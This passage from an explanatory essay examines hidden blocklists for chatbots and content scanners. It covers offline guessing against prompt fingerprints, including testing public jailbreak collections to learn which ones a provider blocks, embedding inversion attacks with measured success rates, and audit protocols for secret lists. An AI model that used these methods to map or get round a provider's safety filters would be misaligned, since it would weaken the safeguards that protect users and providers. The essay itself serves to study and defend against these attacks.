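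Adding more flips gives only limited protection against guessing. At the most private setting in the table, a right guess would differ in about 336 places and an unrelated one in about 384, a large enough gap to tell them apart most of the time. The guesser has an advantage over the honest services because only one of the two fingerprints he compares contains random flips. So a setting that makes the fingerprints nearly useless for finding paraphrases can still let someone check a guess. These figures assume that unrelated prompts are random strings of digits. Real prompts are probably somewhat closer together, which would make guessing only slightly harder.

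Removing personal information from a text before fingerprinting it prevents someone guessing at the text from confirming details such as names, but they can still confirm the rest.

Gill and colleagues didn't design BinaryShield to withstand this. They assume an attacker can send prompts to the services but can't see any fingerprints. They write that the random flips make it practically impossible to reconstruct a prompt, but acknowledge that they didn't test any reconstruction attacks. BinaryShield may be adequate between two services that already guard their logs carefully, but that doesn't mean a company could safely publish its fingerprints or store them on users' devices.

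### Guessing offline

Fingerprints are useful for sharing because every service computes them the same way. This also lets anyone who knows the method and has a copy of the fingerprints test guesses on their own computer, with no query limit and nobody seeing the attempts. MIGP prevents this with a secret key, which BinaryShield lacks. The key means that Nadia's browser has to contact the service for every guess.

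A guesser learns more when the entries are more predictable. A private conversation is hard to guess word for word. Jailbreaks are easier because large collections are public, and the guesser could test the prompts in one to see which the provider had listed. He could also start with a rough guess and see how close it came, which he can't learn from a chatbot's refusals.

Organisations that share image hashes, for instance through Facebook's ThreatExchange, take the same risk because the hashing method is public, according to Hua and colleagues. Private matching protocols avoid handing out hashes that can be compared. For instance, *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026) describes a check for near matches that hides the list from the user and the user's item from the server.

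Lists inside software that users install are especially exposed, and outsiders have recovered concealed filter lists after companies shipped them in scrambled form.

### Rebuilding text from embeddings

An attacker who has the full embeddings may not need to guess, because a trained model can turn an embedding back into text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* on three embedding models, using 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text exactly, ignoring capitals.

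| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, a free model | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| mistral-embed, from Mistral | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| text-embedding-3-small, from OpenAI | 24.5% | 47.4% |

The health questions may have been easier because many of them use stock phrases to ask for things like the symptoms of a disease. When the attack didn't recover the exact words, it usually produced something close in meaning. Elaasar and Lopes tried only one attack and trained it once per model, so the table doesn't prove that OpenAI's embeddings are inherently less private than the others. In their best result, the researchers who invented this attack had recovered 92% of somewhat longer texts exactly.

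That attack has to be trained separately for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents one that works on any model without this training. It recovered sensitive information from the embeddings of Enron emails more than 80% of the time for every model tested. The paper concludes that a company whose embeddings leak should act as though the documents themselves had leaked.

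A provider can add random noise to embeddings as a defence, but it can't assume that the amount that stops one attack will stop the next. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the inventors of the original attack argued that a little noise would defeat it without making searches much less accurate. The newer attack still worked with small amounts of noise.

Keeping the embedding model secret should help more. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the known reconstruction attacks and finds that all of them need either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts paired with their embeddings. But services that share embeddings have to use the same model, so each of them has access to it.

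These attacks all started from full embeddings. BinaryShield's fingerprints contain far less information, since they keep only the sign of each number in the embedding and flip an eighth of those signs. Reconstructing a prompt from a fingerprint must be harder, but how much harder is unknown.

### Hidden lists can contain mistakes

These are all reasons to keep lists secret. But if outsiders can't probe a list, they can't find out whether it blocks things it shouldn't.

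Mistakes do happen. Teague and Cohney (2024), in *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, cite an Irish police report on suspected child abuse images the force received in 2020 from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. More than 10% of the images weren't child abuse material. A milder example, involving a prompt, is the travel itinerary that GuardrailAgent stored as a jailbreak, which is known only because researchers published it.

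People can also add entries on purpose. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) recounts that when Apple announced in 2021 that it would check photos against a hidden list, critics worried that governments could pressure Apple or the organisation supplying the list to add other images. Teague and Cohney give the example of Australian journalists who published leaked documents about alleged war crimes. The police raided their broadcaster to find the source. If the police could have added the leaked images to a hidden list, the matches might have led them to the source.

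Similarity matching allows a third kind of abuse, by outsiders. Teague and Cohney describe an attacker who makes a terrorist image with the same similarity hash as the famous photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square. If the authorities find the terrorist image and add it to the blocklist, the system will flag everyone who shares the photograph.

A chatbot's blocklist could go wrong in the same ways. An entry about a protest could block questions about it, and users would see only a refusal. A journalist who suspected this would have to send many differently worded questions and record which ones the chatbot refused. This would look a lot like probing to the provider, and limits on queries would stop the journalist too.

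### Checking a list without reading it

In 2023, Thomas and colleagues published protocols meant to hold the operators of a hidden list accountable. They compared eight earlier designs for private checking, including Apple's, and found that none let users verify where the entries came from or whether everyone had the same list.

Suppose a charity compiles a list of harmful documents and a messaging company checks for them on users' phones. The faster of the two protocols would work as follows.

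1. The charity hashes each document and signs the hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can make but anyone can check.
2. The company combines each hash with its own secret key, much as MIGP does with passwords. It encrypts the charity's signature so that only someone who has the document can read it.
3. Each phone downloads the whole protected list. To check a document, the phone gets the document's code from the company through the same kind of blinded exchange that Nadia's browser used, then looks for the code in its copy of the list.
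4. If the phone finds the code, it decrypts the signature and checks it. If the signature isn't valid, the phone treats the document as harmless.

A user whose document is blocked by mistake can publish it with the signature, which proves to anyone, including a court or a newspaper, that the charity listed it. Publishing also reveals that the user had the document, which could be a serious problem if it is embarrassing or illegal.

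The company might still try to send certain people a different list. To prevent this, it keeps a public record of every version in a Merkle tree, which condenses a long record into one short code, or hash. If there are eight versions, A to H, the company hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps going until one hash remains. Changing any version would change the final hash. To prove that version C is in the record, the company needs to supply only three other hashes: one for D, one for A and B together, and one for E to H together.

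Each phone hashes the list it received and checks that the hash matches the latest entry in the record. Outsiders can check that the company only adds to the record and can see how often the list changes. They would notice if the company kept switching between two lists, but they can't see what is on either one.

Only an auditor with access to the original documents can check a blocklist's contents. The auditor recomputes the codes to confirm that the list matches the documents, then judges whether the documents are harmful.

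| What someone can verify | Who can verify it | What they have to see |
|---|---|---|
| The charity listed a particular document | The user, and anyone the user shows | That document and its signature |
| Everyone has the same list | Every phone, and any outsider | Hashes only |
| The list contains only harmful documents | An auditor whom the company trusts | Every document |

The public can verify that the list is the same for everyone, but has to trust the auditor's judgment that the list is good. Thomas and colleagues don't recommend who the auditor should be. They assume that users will report mistakes they find and that someone will correct them, but they concede that this may not happen.

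These checks take little computation. Each one takes less than 0.2 milliseconds on a 2022 phone and less than 0.1 milliseconds on the server, plus network delays. A list of a million entries, with one signature each, takes up about 98 megabytes on the phone. The company still has to limit queries to stop people from working out what is on the list.

The other protocol is for lists that are too big for a phone. The server keeps the list and uses homomorphic encryption to send the phone the relevant part without learning which part that is. This takes the server 183 milliseconds per check for about 54,000 entries and 1.4 seconds for about 870,000.

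A list of 13,811 prompts, the number in the codebook study, would take up only about 1.4 megabytes on the phone. But both protocols detect only exact matches, so they would miss reworded requests.

### Proving that something is not on the list

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed checks for systems that compare images with a hidden list, including those that look for similar images. Two of them also wrote the 2021 protocol for encrypted messaging described earlier. The 2023 protocols let the public verify that outside groups have approved the list and that a particular lawful image isn't on it. They ensure that users eventually find out about false matches, which matters in systems that report matches to the service instead of the user. The researchers describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing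 systems.

A proof of absence could reassure people who fear that a specific item is on the list. A human rights group, for example, could ask for proof that the Tiananmen photograph isn't listed. Teague and Cohney object that such proofs work only if you know what to look for. A proof of absence wouldn't have helped the Australian source, because nobody outside would have known which images to ask about.

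Teague and Cohney also point out that it is hard to prove that a list contains nothing close to a given item. This is a bigger problem for a paraphrase-tolerant list. The theatre could prove that "Who was the first magician to saw a woman in half?" isn't on its list, but at a threshold of 0.90 its chatbot would still block the question, because the question scores 0.94 against the list's only entry. To reassure visitors, the theatre would have to prove that no entry scores 0.90 or more against their question.

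With a chatbot, a public commitment to a list also wouldn't prove that the provider used it, because the provider does its own checking. In Thomas and colleagues' design, the phone does the checking, so the list used can be confirmed there.

An auditor the provider trusts could avoid most of these problems. The auditor could read the entries, run a large set of harmless questions through the real filter with no query limit, and count how many it blocks.
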